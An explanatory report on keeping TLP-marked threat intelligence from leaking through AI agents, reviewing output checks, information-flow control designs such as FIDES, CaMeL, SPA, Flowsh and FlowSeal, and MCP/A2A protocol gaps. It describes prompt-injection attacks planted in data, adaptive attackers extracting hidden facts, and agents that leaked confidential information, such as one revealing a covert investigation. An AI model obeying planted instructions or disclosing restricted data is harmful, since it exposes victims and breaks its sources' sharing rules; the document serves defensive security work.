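*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of systems that fetch documents for language models, similarly concludes that checking a user's identity before the search is not enough, because ordinary permission rules do little to limit what a model writes once it has the text.

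### Checking messages before they leave

An output check can require a person's approval. In OpenCTI's assistant, an operator can choose which tools need it. OpenCTI's *Interactions using AI (chatbot)* explains that the assistant then stops and shows the tool and the exact values it would send. If the user chooses "Yes, always", the approval also covers later unattended scheduled runs, so an analyst who approves one harmless email this way may also have approved many that nobody will read.

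Software can also search each message for particular words. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a check that compared every response with a fixed list of secrets. No secrets got through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the test eventually failed. The search doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so it can still catch a password that an attacker has persuaded the model to reveal.

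This check works because the operator knows every secret in advance. The bank's software could add the payroll domain to the list automatically, since STIX stores it in a structured field. The credit union's name appears only in the free-text description, so an analyst would probably have to add it by hand. The software would also have to recognise different spellings. Security staff often write a malicious domain as "payroll-login[.]example" so that nobody clicks on it by mistake, and a search for the ordinary spelling would miss that version.

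The next table shows how both controls handle the bulletin if the filter uses the requester's rights and the output check blocks the domain and the credit union's name in any message leaving the bank.

| Request | What the agent can read | Effect of the output check | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security asks for a briefing | Everything | None, because the message stays inside the bank | None |
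| Security analyst briefs the outside provider | Everything | Blocks the name and the domain | Some ISACs allow the provider to have the domain |
| Account manager, cleared for GREEN, warns a client | The advice | None | The client may need the domain |
| Insurer's agent asks a question, and the bank's agent uses the security team's rights | Everything | Blocks the name and the domain | A description of the victim can still get out |
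| Communications officer, cleared for GREEN, writes a public notice | The advice | None | GREEN material may not go on a public website |

A fixed rule for tools that publish to the web would solve the last problem. To handle the outside provider, the bank needs a list of approved recipients for each kind of information.

An output check also has to cover every way that information can leave. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to schedule a dismissal meeting and revealed a covert investigation to the employee concerned. The paper lists calendar descriptions and group threads among the places where an agent can reach too wide an audience, and a check that inspected only emails would miss both.

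### What word matching misses

The bank's agent could tell the insurer that the victim was "a mid-sized credit union that changed payroll companies in May". This description contains neither the name nor the domain, so the output check would let it through, and the insurer could probably identify the victim.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *Protection Is Not One Event*. They gave a Qwen3 8B model documents that contained hidden facts, and used a guard that looked for runs of eight tokens (words or word fragments) copied from a document. The guard reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the earlier answers, recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts.

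Liu and colleagues also reviewed 118 studies of such defences. Adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 33% to 38% of the studies that measured what the model's answers revealed, but in only 4% of those that measured access control. This is some evidence for keeping protected text from the model where possible. But the comparison is weak, because few of the studies tested adaptive attackers and only 14 measured what the answers revealed.

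Sometimes no single record contains the secret. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 cases in which an agent could learn something private only by combining several conversations. In one, a user mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. A public directory later shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic.

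They then gave a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, ordinary tasks that did not require the private fact, and told it not to volunteer such facts. When the model saw the full history, it revealed the whole connection at least twice in three attempts in 22.9% of cases. When one of six memory systems selected what the model saw, the figure was 5.9% to 13.9%, partly because the memory systems failed to retrieve some of the relevant facts.

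A threat-intelligence agent could make the same kind of connection. A GREEN bulletin might describe an attack on a credit union soon after it changed payroll companies, while a press release names a credit union that had just made such a change. Each record would pass a retrieval filter on its own, but the two together would identify the victim. An output check would not catch the name unless it was already on the check's list.

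Another language model can look for these less obvious disclosures. *ARBITER* (2025) used models to check whether an employee's role permitted access to a document, and they were right 85% of the time on invented data. It concluded that the approach was promising but not ready for use.

Staab and colleagues had more success by making an agent plan each disclosure before acting. The agent considers what the recipient already knows and could work out, then shortens the message, blocks it or asks the user. Without this planning, six models completed 13.0% to 52.9% of task sequences with no detected privacy violation. Planning raised that share by 22 to 55 percentage points, whereas a simple instruction to protect privacy made little difference.

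In those tests, the agent had to guess who was allowed to know each fact. The bank's software could supply much of that information from the marking and staff records, which would probably help. But the model would still have to judge whether "a mid-sized credit union" is enough to identify the victim, and an attacker's instructions in the bulletin could influence that judgement. The bank should therefore keep the fixed checks on recipients and known secrets, and use a model only to block or hold messages that have passed those checks.

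## Tracking markings through an agent's work

A retrieval filter has to let the bank's agent read the AMBER domain so that the agent can search the logs for it. The filter cannot then track whether the agent includes the domain in its emails to customers.

Information-flow control closes this gap by having software label each piece of data, carry the labels along when it combines data, and check them before any data leaves the system. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the mathematics behind this method in 1976, and researchers have recently adapted it to agents.

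### How the labels work

The version that suits TLP best labels each item with its reader set, the people permitted to read it. For example, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an email's readers are its sender and recipients.

One item is more restricted than another if its readers are only some of the other's readers. Data may move from a less restricted item to a more restricted one but not back, so an agent may copy a public notice into a confidential report but not the reverse. Some pairs of items can't be ordered this way. If Alice and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carol may read another, neither file is more restricted than the other.

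When software combines two items, only people who may read both may read the result. If A, B and C may read the first item and B, C and D the second, the combination is for B and C. In symbols, the reader set of the combination is the intersection of the two original sets:

```text
readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Send a message only if every recipient is in readers(message).
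```

Both lines are simple set operations, so a gate can apply them without understanding the text or consulting the model.

Costa and colleagues also give each item an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, which records whether an attacker could have written it. A mixture counts as untrusted if any part of it is. The gate can then stop an agent from taking an important action based on untrusted text, which protects against prompt injection. TLP has no equivalent label. The bank's agent would need both kinds, because threat reports often quote attackers.

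### TLP labels as reader sets

| Label | Reader set |
|---|---|
| TLP:CLEAR | Everyone |
| TLP:GREEN | The members of the relevant community, and never a channel that the public can read |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the bank, and its cybersecurity clients, who need the information |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the bank who need the information |
| TLP:RED | The individuals who received it |

Only the CLEAR marking is enough by itself to determine who may read an item. For the other markings, the bank has to work out the permitted readers from its own records and each ISAC's rules, so two items of the same colour can have different readers.

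A colour marking does not identify who may read the information, and this is clearest with RED. Suppose 12 people attend one RED briefing and 9 attend another, with 2 people attending both. One of those 2 asks an agent for a joint summary. Under the intersection rule, only the 2 people who attended both briefings may read it.

The rule that gives mixed text its most restrictive colour would correctly mark the summary RED, but the colour doesn't record which briefings' attendee lists apply. A gate that checks only the colour would have to choose an audience without that information. Using the first briefing's list would tell 10 people about a meeting they did not attend. Using the second list would expose the first briefing to 7 people, and merging the lists would let 17 of the 19 attendees read about a briefing they missed. If no one attended both briefings, nobody would be allowed to read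 the summary, and the agent should not write one.

Reader sets also remove the need to rank the colours. The bakery that buys security monitoring may be in an AMBER item's reader set but not in a GREEN item's. The bakery is then not allowed to see text that combines the two items, and no special rule is needed.

The company that runs a hosted model is also a reader. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted and check labels just before tool calls, but they note that the same check can run earlier, before the agent queries the model. The bank should check labels at that point. It can then list the model company as a reader of AMBER information if the ISAC's rules allow it, and process RED briefings on its own computers.

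### The bulletin's five requests

Suppose the ISAC lets the bank share AMBER information with its staff and with contractors who have a duty of confidentiality, but requires AMBER+STRICT information to stay inside the bank. Also suppose that the business customer buys only banking services, and that the bank treats security staff at its provider, the insurer and the customer as part of the GREEN community.

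| Request | Parts the recipient may read | What the reader set cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Brief the head of security | Advice, domain and description | Little, since the role makes the need clear |
| Brief the outsourced provider | Advice and domain | Which of the provider's analysts need the domain |
| Warn the business customer | Advice | Nothing; the customer may need the domain, but needing it does not make the customer a client |
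| Answer the insurer's agent | Advice | Who will read the answer, and what for |
| Post to the public website | None | Nothing, because no part is open to everyone |

The bank can express need to know as a smaller reader set, for example one that includes only the provider's analysts who work on its network, as long as somebody decides this in advance. But a general reader set cannot reflect that an analyst needed the domain on Monday and no longer needed it by Friday.

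A reader set lists the people who may receive information but does not record what they may use it for. If the ISAC treated all its members as one organisation and the insurer was a member, the insurer's staff could receive the domain. They might use it to block the attack, or to work out which policyholders to charge more. AMBER permits only the first use, but the gate would allow disclosure for either. The bank would still need a separate check on the intended use.

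These answers also assume that each reply draws only on the permitted parts. If the agent reads the whole bulletin before writing to the provider, everything its model writes next inherits the tightest restriction in its context. Here that is the description's restriction, which allows only bank staff to read the text, so the gate would block the message even if it contained only the GREEN advice. To be useful, the agent has to work with information that its model has not read.

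### Hiding data from the planning model

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues designed, uses variables to limit what data enters the planning model's context. When a tool returns data that is more restricted than the current context, ordinary code stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#domain`. The model, which chooses the tool calls, can pass the name to a tool without seeing the contents.

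The agent sometimes has to read the contents, for example to summarise them. FIDES sends them to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. That answer carries the combined label of everything that went into it. In FIDES's notation, the provider's briefing might go like this:

```text
search_bulletins("payroll phishing")
    #advice        readers: bank, provider, insurer, customer
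    #domain        readers: bank, provider
    #description   readers: bank

query_llm("Write a warning for a security team", #advice, #domain)
    #draft         readers: bank, provider

send_message(to = provider, message = #draft)     sent
send_message(to = insurer,  message = #draft)     blocked
```

If the planner had included `#description`, the draft would have been restricted to the bank's staff and the gate would have blocked both messages. The planner can make a bad choice, and the isolated model can write a bad warning, but neither can change the labels.

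Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the gate stops the agent from passing restricted data directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, provided the labels and rules are right. It does not stop people from drawing conclusions from which actions the agent takes. In the log search, FIDES could use the hidden domain to find the affected customers and send each of them the GREEN advice. A customer who received the email could infer that the bank had found something in its logs. A guarantee that ruled out such inferences would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had handled restricted data. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, and the bank would agree, at least for this task.

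CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, separates the two models more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026) explain in *SPA* that one model turns the user's request into code before it sees any outside data, and an isolated model interprets that data while the code runs. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and every tool has its own policy for checking that record. These policies can be more detailed than a simple label comparison, but the guarantee then depends on each one being correct.

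Reviewers also have definite code to examine. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that standard program-analysis methods can trace how data would move through the code. They describe FIDES in the same way, although FIDES actually chooses its tool calls one at a time.

That difference affects what each agent can do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what its tools return. A CaMeL agent could therefore follow "look up the domain and brief the provider" but would struggle with "read the bulletin and do whatever it recommends". FIDES can choose to open a variable and read it, but the model's context then takes on that variable's restrictions.

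### Four designs from 2026

Girrens and Wang extend the idea of planning first. Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan, checks every step against the labels, and runs nothing if any tool call would break a rule. It also stores the label of each result, so information the agent saves one day is still restricted the next.

SPA covers some inferences that FIDES ignores. If a step runs only because of restricted data, that step inherits the restriction. A plan that loops over the affected customers and emails each one would carry the AMBER label from the log search, even if every email contained only GREEN advice. SPA would reject the plan unless the email tool could accept AMBER data. This is safer than FIDES's approach but less convenient. SPA also sets its limits for each tool rather than each recipient, so the bank might need one email tool for colleagues and another for customers.

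*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes Flowsh, a system for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. A single command can start several programs, and nobody can reliably predict what they will read, so Flowsh monitors the command as it runs. It records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds file changes until the command finishes and checks network requests before they leave. If a change or request breaks a rule, Flowsh refers it to a person.

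Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If the agent saves a summary of the bulletin and reads it again a week later, the restriction still applies. The guarantee depends on the operator having labelled files and servers correctly and on nobody having compromised the computer outside the agent's sandbox.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat: a user who tricks the agent into revealing someone else's information. Its system, FlowSeal, takes ownership labels from sources such as email sender fields and document permissions. It also applies the intersection rule, so a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. Code intercepts every outgoing message or edit, regardless of how the agent interprets its task.

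FlowSeal's last step is less certain because it relies on a model's judgement. When the agent has read protected records and wants to write to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model compares the records with the proposed text and returns SAFE or BLOCKED. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an outsider unless this model makes a mistake. They leave prompt injection to other defences. The FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published checks labels in ordinary code, although Shim and colleagues criticise FIDES for relying on the model for enforcement. At the moment of release, FlowSeal depends more on a model's judgement than FIDES does.

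Prudentia, from Kolluri and colleagues, builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the labels and rules are, so that the planner can look for a plan that complies, and it adds no new restriction. The planner must justify opening a variable before it opens it. It can also ask the user to vouch once for a piece of untrusted text, such as an email with ten harmless chores, instead of asking for approval of each later action.

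### Security, completed tasks and cost

Three of these designs have results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The rows below come from different models and sets of tasks, so comparisons are useful only within a row.

| Design | Successful attacks or leaks | Tasks completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | None, against 152 for an unprotected agent | 50%, against 84% unprotected | 36.8 approvals across the benchmark, in Kolluri and colleagues' tests |
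| Prudentia | None, if people refuse the actions that attacks cause | 73.2% with approvals, against 75.7% for FIDES | 19.2 approvals, against 36.8 for FIDES |
| SPA | None in 949 attempts, against 4 without label checks | 29.0%, against 53.0% without label checks | About 53% of runs stopped at the label check |
| Flowsh, office tasks | None in 40 runs without approvals, against 51 in 51 for a permissive sandbox | 88.2% with approvals, against 96.1% for the sandbox | 1.2 approvals per completed task, against 6.7; 25% more time and 55% more tokens |
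| FlowSeal | 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked | 72.4%, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence | About 18% more money and 37% more time than no defence |

FIDES's percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, using GPT-4o. An agent with the label check but no hidden variables also stopped every attack, and it completed 42% of the tasks. The label check is therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hidden variables recover some of the usefulness lost to it. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the simpler agent in tasks completed grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

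CaMeL appears to reduce task completion by a roughly similar amount. Kolluri and colleagues cite the two papers together for a loss of up to 30% in task completion on AgentDojo. They argue that such comparisons are unfair, because in real use the unprotected agent would need a person to approve its important actions. When they allowed no approvals, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. This is a good argument for using such protections at a bank that would otherwise make an analyst approve every message.

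Labels reduced task completion most in SPA. Planning before reading anything stopped all but four attacks, and the label check stopped those four but also cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Most rejected plans used untrusted tool output in an action that required trusted input. Few failures involved who could read the data, so a bank that checked only reader sets would probably lose fewer tasks, but it would also lose some protection.

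FlowSeal's results depend heavily on the model that makes the final decision. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always blocked, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that always allowed, one kind of deceptive request extracted 24.9% of the sensitive items, compared with 0.5% for the full system. The same requests extracted 52.2% when the only defence was a prompt telling the agent to verify identity and consent.

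None of these experiments used TLP, and most provide more evidence about prompt injection than about reader sets. Costa and colleagues hid data only when it was untrusted, not because it was confidential, and Kolluri and colleagues did the same. FIDES's design covers the payroll example above, but its tests did not include such a case.

Flowsh's results are the most relevant to threat intelligence, because Kim and colleagues reported separately on tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data, as a bulletin does when it quotes an attacker and has a restricted audience. Flowsh completed 21 of 27 such runs when an ideal approver answered its questions, and 6 of 27 when nobody answered. In one run without approvals, the agent had taken a meeting date from an email that the invitees were not allowed to read. It asked the user to confirm the date and did not send the invitation.

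### An exception that TLP does not allow

Flowsh's standard policy has an exception that a bank would have to remove. It lets the agent send confidential data to someone outside the reader set as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent. The reasoning is that, with no attacker involved, the user must have intended to share it. Kolluri and colleagues used the same exception.

The reasoning works for a user's own secrets but not for an ISAC's. If an account manager deliberately asks the agent to send the AMBER domain to an unauthorised customer, the message breaks the marking even though no attacker is involved. A bank could trigger this exception by accident by labelling the feed from its own ISAC as "trusted", which seems a natural choice.

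Operators can switch the exception off, but Kim and colleagues expect that to increase approval requests. The approval counts in the table are therefore probably too low for an agent that has to obey TLP.

### Labels that accumulate

Reader sets can only shrink as an agent works. An agent that has read both RED briefings can write to two people. If it then reads a third RED document that neither of them received, it can't write to anyone. Researchers call this label creep, and it is the most serious practical objection to information-flow control.

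Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured label creep in a simulation without language models. They generated 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five or more agents, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. An agent that saw sensitive data stayed restricted for the rest of the task. They measured harm as the share of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

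Three changes to the design helped:

- **Direct connections.** An agent that passes on a message also picks up its label, so fewer intermediaries meant less spreading. With four sensitive calls, sending everything through one central agent restricted about 5 percentage points more calls than the ideal layout.
- **More agents.** Each agent has its own context, so a restriction on one leaves others free. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.
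- **Grouped tools.** Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents kept the labels away from the rest.

The bank could use the third idea by having one agent read ISAC bulletins and another handle ordinary customer email. But in a simulation by Gregory and colleagues, even the ideal layout, in which every agent passed data directly to the agent that needed it, left many calls restricted. They conclude that system design can reduce label creep but cannot prevent it. The simulation had no hidden variables and no way to relax a label, so it overstates the problem for an agent like FIDES.

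Hidden variables are one reply to the objection, and software can apply the same idea to a whole subtask. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses LIO, an existing programming library, to run a subtask in isolation. The subtask reads restricted data, takes on that data's label, and returns a sealed result. The main agent's label rises only when it opens that result. The bank's agent could have a subtask compare ten RED documents and file the answer for the one person allowed to read it, then go back to writing public advice.

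Starting a new conversation also clears the context, but this is safe only if saved files and memories keep their labels. Otherwise the agent could save a RED fact in one conversation and read it back in the next as an ordinary note, which Flowsh and SPA both prevent.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

An analyst can trace which inputs affected which outputs in an ordinary program. But a language model processes everything in its context together, and nobody can reliably tell which words shaped its answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes separating these influences as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, the safe assumption is that every output carries the markings of all its inputs.

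This assumption blocks a lot of harmless text. If the bank's model has read the description of the attack and then writes "Please call us if you have questions", that sentence can go only to bank staff. Kim and colleagues accept similar overblocking in the shell, where Flowsh counts a file as read once a command opens it, even if the command never reads its contents.

Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that tries to narrow the assumption by estimating which inputs influenced an answer, then having the model write the answer again with only those inputs. The new text can carry a less restrictive label because the other material is no longer in the model's context. When the bank knows the recipient in advance, filtering by recipient avoids the problem, because the restricted text never enters the context.

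Another approach, used by FlowSeal, is to have a second model judge whether restricted information actually got into the text. This lets more harmless messages through, but it replaces a fixed rule with a judgement that is sometimes wrong. For a RED briefing, where a single sentence could expose the victim, it seems acceptable to keep the fixed rule and block some harmless messages.

### Wrong and forged labels

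A gate enforces whatever label it has. If an analyst marks the credit union's name CLEAR by mistake, information-flow control will carry that label through every summary and release them all. Girrens and Wang point out that a wrong policy can likewise block safe work or admit unsafe work. A platform that drops a label during import causes the same kind of problem, because the error occurs before the gate checks anything.

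The software therefore needs a strict default for missing labels. In an example configuration for Flowsh, a file without a label is untrusted and only the user may read it. An unmarked ISAC bulletin can be restricted to the readers allowed by that ISAC's default colour.

Software can resist forged labels more easily than wrong ones if it ignores labels inside the text. A gate that takes the label from the marking field of an authenticated feed is unaffected by a "TLP:CLEAR" inside a quoted phishing email. Similarly, Flowsh discards any labels that a command tries to write to a file and stores its own.

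*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes labels and the code that propagates and enforces them among the components that must be trustworthy for the rest of the system to be secure. An agent should therefore have no ordinary tool for changing labels. OpenCTI's tools can remove markings, so a bank whose agents use them should at least require a person to approve every change that widens a marking's audience, and should never accept such a change from an agent that has read untrusted text.

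The bank should also check that whoever sets a label has the right to do so. Authenticating an email proves who sent it, but not that the sender was the source of the information. If another ISAC member forwards the bulletin with the description marked GREEN, the bank's software should compare the forwarded copy with the original and keep the stricter reader set until the ISAC confirms the change.

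### Declassification and the source's permission

An agent that can only tighten restrictions eventually becomes useless, so every practical system needs declassification, an authorised decision to release information more widely than its label allows. Under TLP, this requires the source's explicit permission.

Most of the agent designs ask the wrong person for approval. Flowsh and Prudentia ask the user, who may be the account manager who wanted to send the message. Under TLP, the account manager's approval counts only if the ISAC has already agreed. Users are also not very careful when they approve requests. Kim and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that people approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

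FlowSeal comes closer because it asks the data's owner for consent, but it works only if the agent makes the request. In a test where the owner was willing to consent and sharing was the right outcome, FlowSeal's agent disclosed 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for agents with prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues attribute the gap to FlowSeal's agent asking for consent less often. For an ISAC, this would mean fewer leaks but also fewer warnings, including warnings it would have approved. The bank's software could instead send the request automatically whenever the gate blocks a message.

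Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting a user declassify a whole item in advance. They argue that whether private information may be released depends too much on the situation, so a person should approve each tool call. The same caution is appropriate for TLP. If the ISAC lets the bank tell one customer about the domain, the software should add that customer to the domain's reader set for that message. Changing the label from AMBER to GREEN would release the domain to a whole community.

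*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a release that is narrow enough. It works once and applies only to a particular agent, recipient and payload, and to the versions of the source and policy that were current at the time. For the business customer, the bank could record the ISAC's answer like this:

```text
permitted by:   ISAC duty analyst, reply attached
item:           malicious domain, bulletin version 1
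recipient:      the customer's IT manager
message:        the exact text that the analyst approved
valid for:      one message
```

If the agent then adds a sentence about a mid-sized credit union, the text no longer matches and the gate blocks it. If the ISAC revises the bulletin, the bank has to ask again. Asking each time would soon become tedious in routine cases, so an ISAC could also grant standing permissions, for example to send AMBER domains to any member's contracted security provider. The bank's software would add the provider to the reader set of every domain from that ISAC and leave the descriptions' reader sets unchanged.

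## What a sender can enforce once another organisation's agent has the data

Suppose the bank's software, with the ISAC's standing permission, sends the AMBER domain to the outsourced security provider. The provider watches the networks of many companies, and its own agent could put the domain in a weekly report to every customer. The bank's gate cannot stop this because it checks only messages leaving the bank.

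The ISAC has the same problem with the bank. Every filter and gate described so far belongs to the bank, and protects the credit union only because the bank chose to build it. The ISAC controls what it sends, to whom and in what form. After that, it relies on the recipient's software and staff, backed by contracts and the threat of lost membership. Label tracking inside the bank's agent does not protect the data once it reaches the provider, because the provider's agent starts with whatever arrived in the message. The marking has to travel with the data, and the provider's software has to act on it.

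### What MCP carries

The current version of MCP, from July 2026, has no field for a sharing marking. A server can attach notes to the content it returns, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) limits these to audience, priority and modification time. The Model Context Protocol page on resources allows only two values for audience, "user" and "assistant". A server can use these to separate text for the person at the screen from text for the model, but not to name the bank or the provider.

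None of the revisions in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds a sensitivity label. The closest is `cacheScope`, a setting that controls whether shared intermediaries may keep a copy of certain responses. An ISAC that offers bulletins through MCP should set it to "private", but this does not limit who may read the bulletins.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets servers attach annotations describing how their tools behave, for example whether a tool only reads data or can delete it. Clients must treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious server could describe a destructive tool as harmless. In a March 2026 blog post, MCP's maintainers wrote that the annotations "aren't enforcement" and recommended network controls or sandboxing to anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks.

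This rule protects the client from a dishonest server. A sharing marking has to protect the server from a client that might ignore it. The bank may have good reason to believe the ISAC's label, but the ISAC has no assurance that the bank's client will obey it.

The most relevant proposal to extend the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is SEP-1913, from engineers at GitHub and OpenAI. It would add flags for sensitive data, private data and suspected malicious activity, along with a record of where the data came from, according to a summary in the discussion of SEP-1862, a related proposal. An MCP developer post says that sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall, and that the record of origins would grow as the agent read more. The proposal was still a draft in July 2026, according to the MCP interest group reviewing it, which can only make recommendations.

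If MCP adopted SEP-1913, the description could reach the provider's software marked as sensitive and as coming from the ISAC. The software would still have to get the list of permitted readers from somewhere else. The record of origin may be more useful than the sensitivity marking, because a gate could use it to look up that ISAC's rules.

ISACs could start sooner with `_meta`, a part of MCP messages that accepts custom fields. A tool result might then look like this, with an invented field name:

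```json
{
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "payroll-login.example imitates a payroll login page"
    }
  ],
  "_meta": {
    "org.example-isac/marking": "TLP:AMBER",
    "org.example-isac/bulletin": "payroll-phish, version 1"
  }
}
```

The maintainers warn that off-the-shelf clients will not read a field they don't recognise. An ISAC would have to get its members to install software that does, which is more realistic than getting the public to install it because the ISAC already sets its members' rules.

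*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a check that a client runs before sending any data to a tool server. The server publishes a signed document stating the level of data it may handle. The client verifies the signature against keys it already trusts, checks that the signer had authority to approve that level, and refuses to call a server whose level is too low. Metere's company, Enclawed, includes the method in its software.

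An ISAC could sign such documents for its members' servers, which would let the bank's gate verify whether the insurer is a member. However, Metere ranks the levels in a single order, so approval for AMBER would not show whose AMBER information the server is allowed to have. The check also does not restrict what is sent over a connection once the client has approved the server.

### What A2A carries

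In the fourth request, the insurer's agent contacts the bank's agent over A2A. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as independent and "potentially opaque", meaning they can work together without access to each other's internal state. This protects both companies' secrets, but it prevents the bank from seeing whether the insurer's agent kept or discarded a marking.

AMBER depends on why the recipient wants the information, but an A2A task carries no declared intent, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents. AGNTCY suggests an extension to add one. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an extension that can check a task's purpose, and whether it involves personal data, before an agent accepts the task. A declared purpose can be false, but the bank would still have a record of what the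 insurer's agent claimed.

An extension could carry a TLP label too. The A2A Protocol documentation bars extensions from adding fields to the core data structures, so the label would have to go in a message's general metadata. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that an agent's card can list the extensions the agent supports. The bank's software could refuse to send marked data to an agent whose card does not list the TLP extension.

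The card is only the other organisation's description of itself. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises builders to treat it as untrusted input, because an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address. Version 1.0 of A2A defines how to sign a card and check the signature. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the card after signing, but the bank must still decide whether the organisation behind the key may receive the data. Ghumare also warns that every agent in a chain can read credentials sent through it. Those agents can read a threat bulletin too, so if the insurer's agent delegates part of its task, the bulletin may reach recipients the bank doesn't know about.

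Other protocols have not solved the problem. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine of them and lists privacy and policy enforcement among the open research gaps.

### Trust domains in LDP

One research design builds more of this into the protocol. Prakash (2026), in *LDP*, presents the LLM Delegate Protocol, in which an agent's identity card includes its legal jurisdiction, its data-handling policy and its trust domain. A trust domain is a boundary within which agents recognise the same identities and security rules. LDP applies checks at three levels:

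- **Message:** each message carries a signature and protection against replay, so that an attacker cannot forge a message or resend an old one.
- **Session:** the two agents confirm that their trust domains are compatible before they start work. They can also negotiate privacy constraints and how much to record for audit.
- **Policy:** a policy engine checks each task against rules on matters such as jurisdiction and what the agent may do.

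An ISAC could form a trust domain with its members. The bank's agent would then reject the insurer's question at the start of the session if the insurer was outside that domain, without using a model to decide.

Prakash reports that in 100 simulated scenarios, LDP detected 96% of unauthorised attempts, compared with 6% for A2A's ordinary access tokens. Prakash describes these figures as properties of the design rather than results from real attacks, and they cover only who gets into a session. Once the insurer's agent has the domain, LDP cannot make the insurer's other software follow the domain's data-handling policy.

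Prakash also found that a model combining agents' answers did worse when the agents attached unreliable confidence scores than when they attached none, which should make designers wary of labels that nobody checks.

### Encryption with conditional keys

The ISAC can keep some control by encrypting the description and holding the key on its own server. To open the description, a recipient's software identifies its user to the server, which releases the key only if the ISAC's policy allows it. Some companies already protect office documents this way. A related technique, attribute-based encryption, builds the policy into the encryption, so a reader can decrypt the text only with a key issued for the right attributes, such as "member" and "security staff". The software then doesn't have to contact the server each time someone opens the description, but it is harder to withdraw a person's access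 later.

Conditional keys prevent people from reading a copy that reaches them by mistake. If the BSI had encrypted its AMBER warnings this way, the organisations that automatically uploaded them to VirusTotal would have exposed only unreadable files. If the provider forwards the encrypted description to a customer, the customer must ask the ISAC for the key, and the ISAC can refuse. TLP already requires recipients to ask the source before sharing more widely, and here the software enforces that rule.

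The server's log also helps the ISAC detect misuse, for instance when one account opens 400 bulletins in an hour. But the log only records openings, not what happens afterwards. Once an authorised analyst has decrypted the description, they can copy it into an email, and their agent can send it to a hosted model or summarise it for a customer. If the ISAC then withdraws the key, it blocks later openings of the encrypted file but does not affect those copies.

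Encryption therefore suits the credit union's name better than the malicious domain. Few people need the name, but the bank's firewalls and mail filters need the domain in plain text to block it.

### Attestation

Ordinary encryption protects data until a program uses it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) also protects data during use, by isolating the program inside the processor so that even the computer's administrator cannot read or change it. The hardware can also sign a report identifying the code it loaded. Checking this report from a distance is called remote attestation.

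The ISAC could combine attestation with conditional keys:

1. The provider starts an approved agent and gate inside a TEE.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains a fingerprint of the software and a public key created inside the TEE.
3. The ISAC checks the signature against the chip maker's keys and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved versions.
4. If both match, the ISAC encrypts the bulletin's key so that only the software inside that TEE can use it.

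The ISAC would then have a gate it trusts running on a computer it does not own. The provider's staff could not switch off the gate and keep reading new bulletins, because the altered software would have a different fingerprint and the ISAC would withhold the key. Of the three methods, only this one can restrict what a recipient's agent does after decryption.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes cMCP, an open-source project that implements part of this arrangement. An agent sends its tool calls through a program running in a TEE. The program allows, blocks or redacts each call under a written policy and produces a signed record of its decisions. An outsider can check the record without trusting the company that ran the agent. cMCP is a developer preview, and its attestation does not yet cover the tool server that receives the call.

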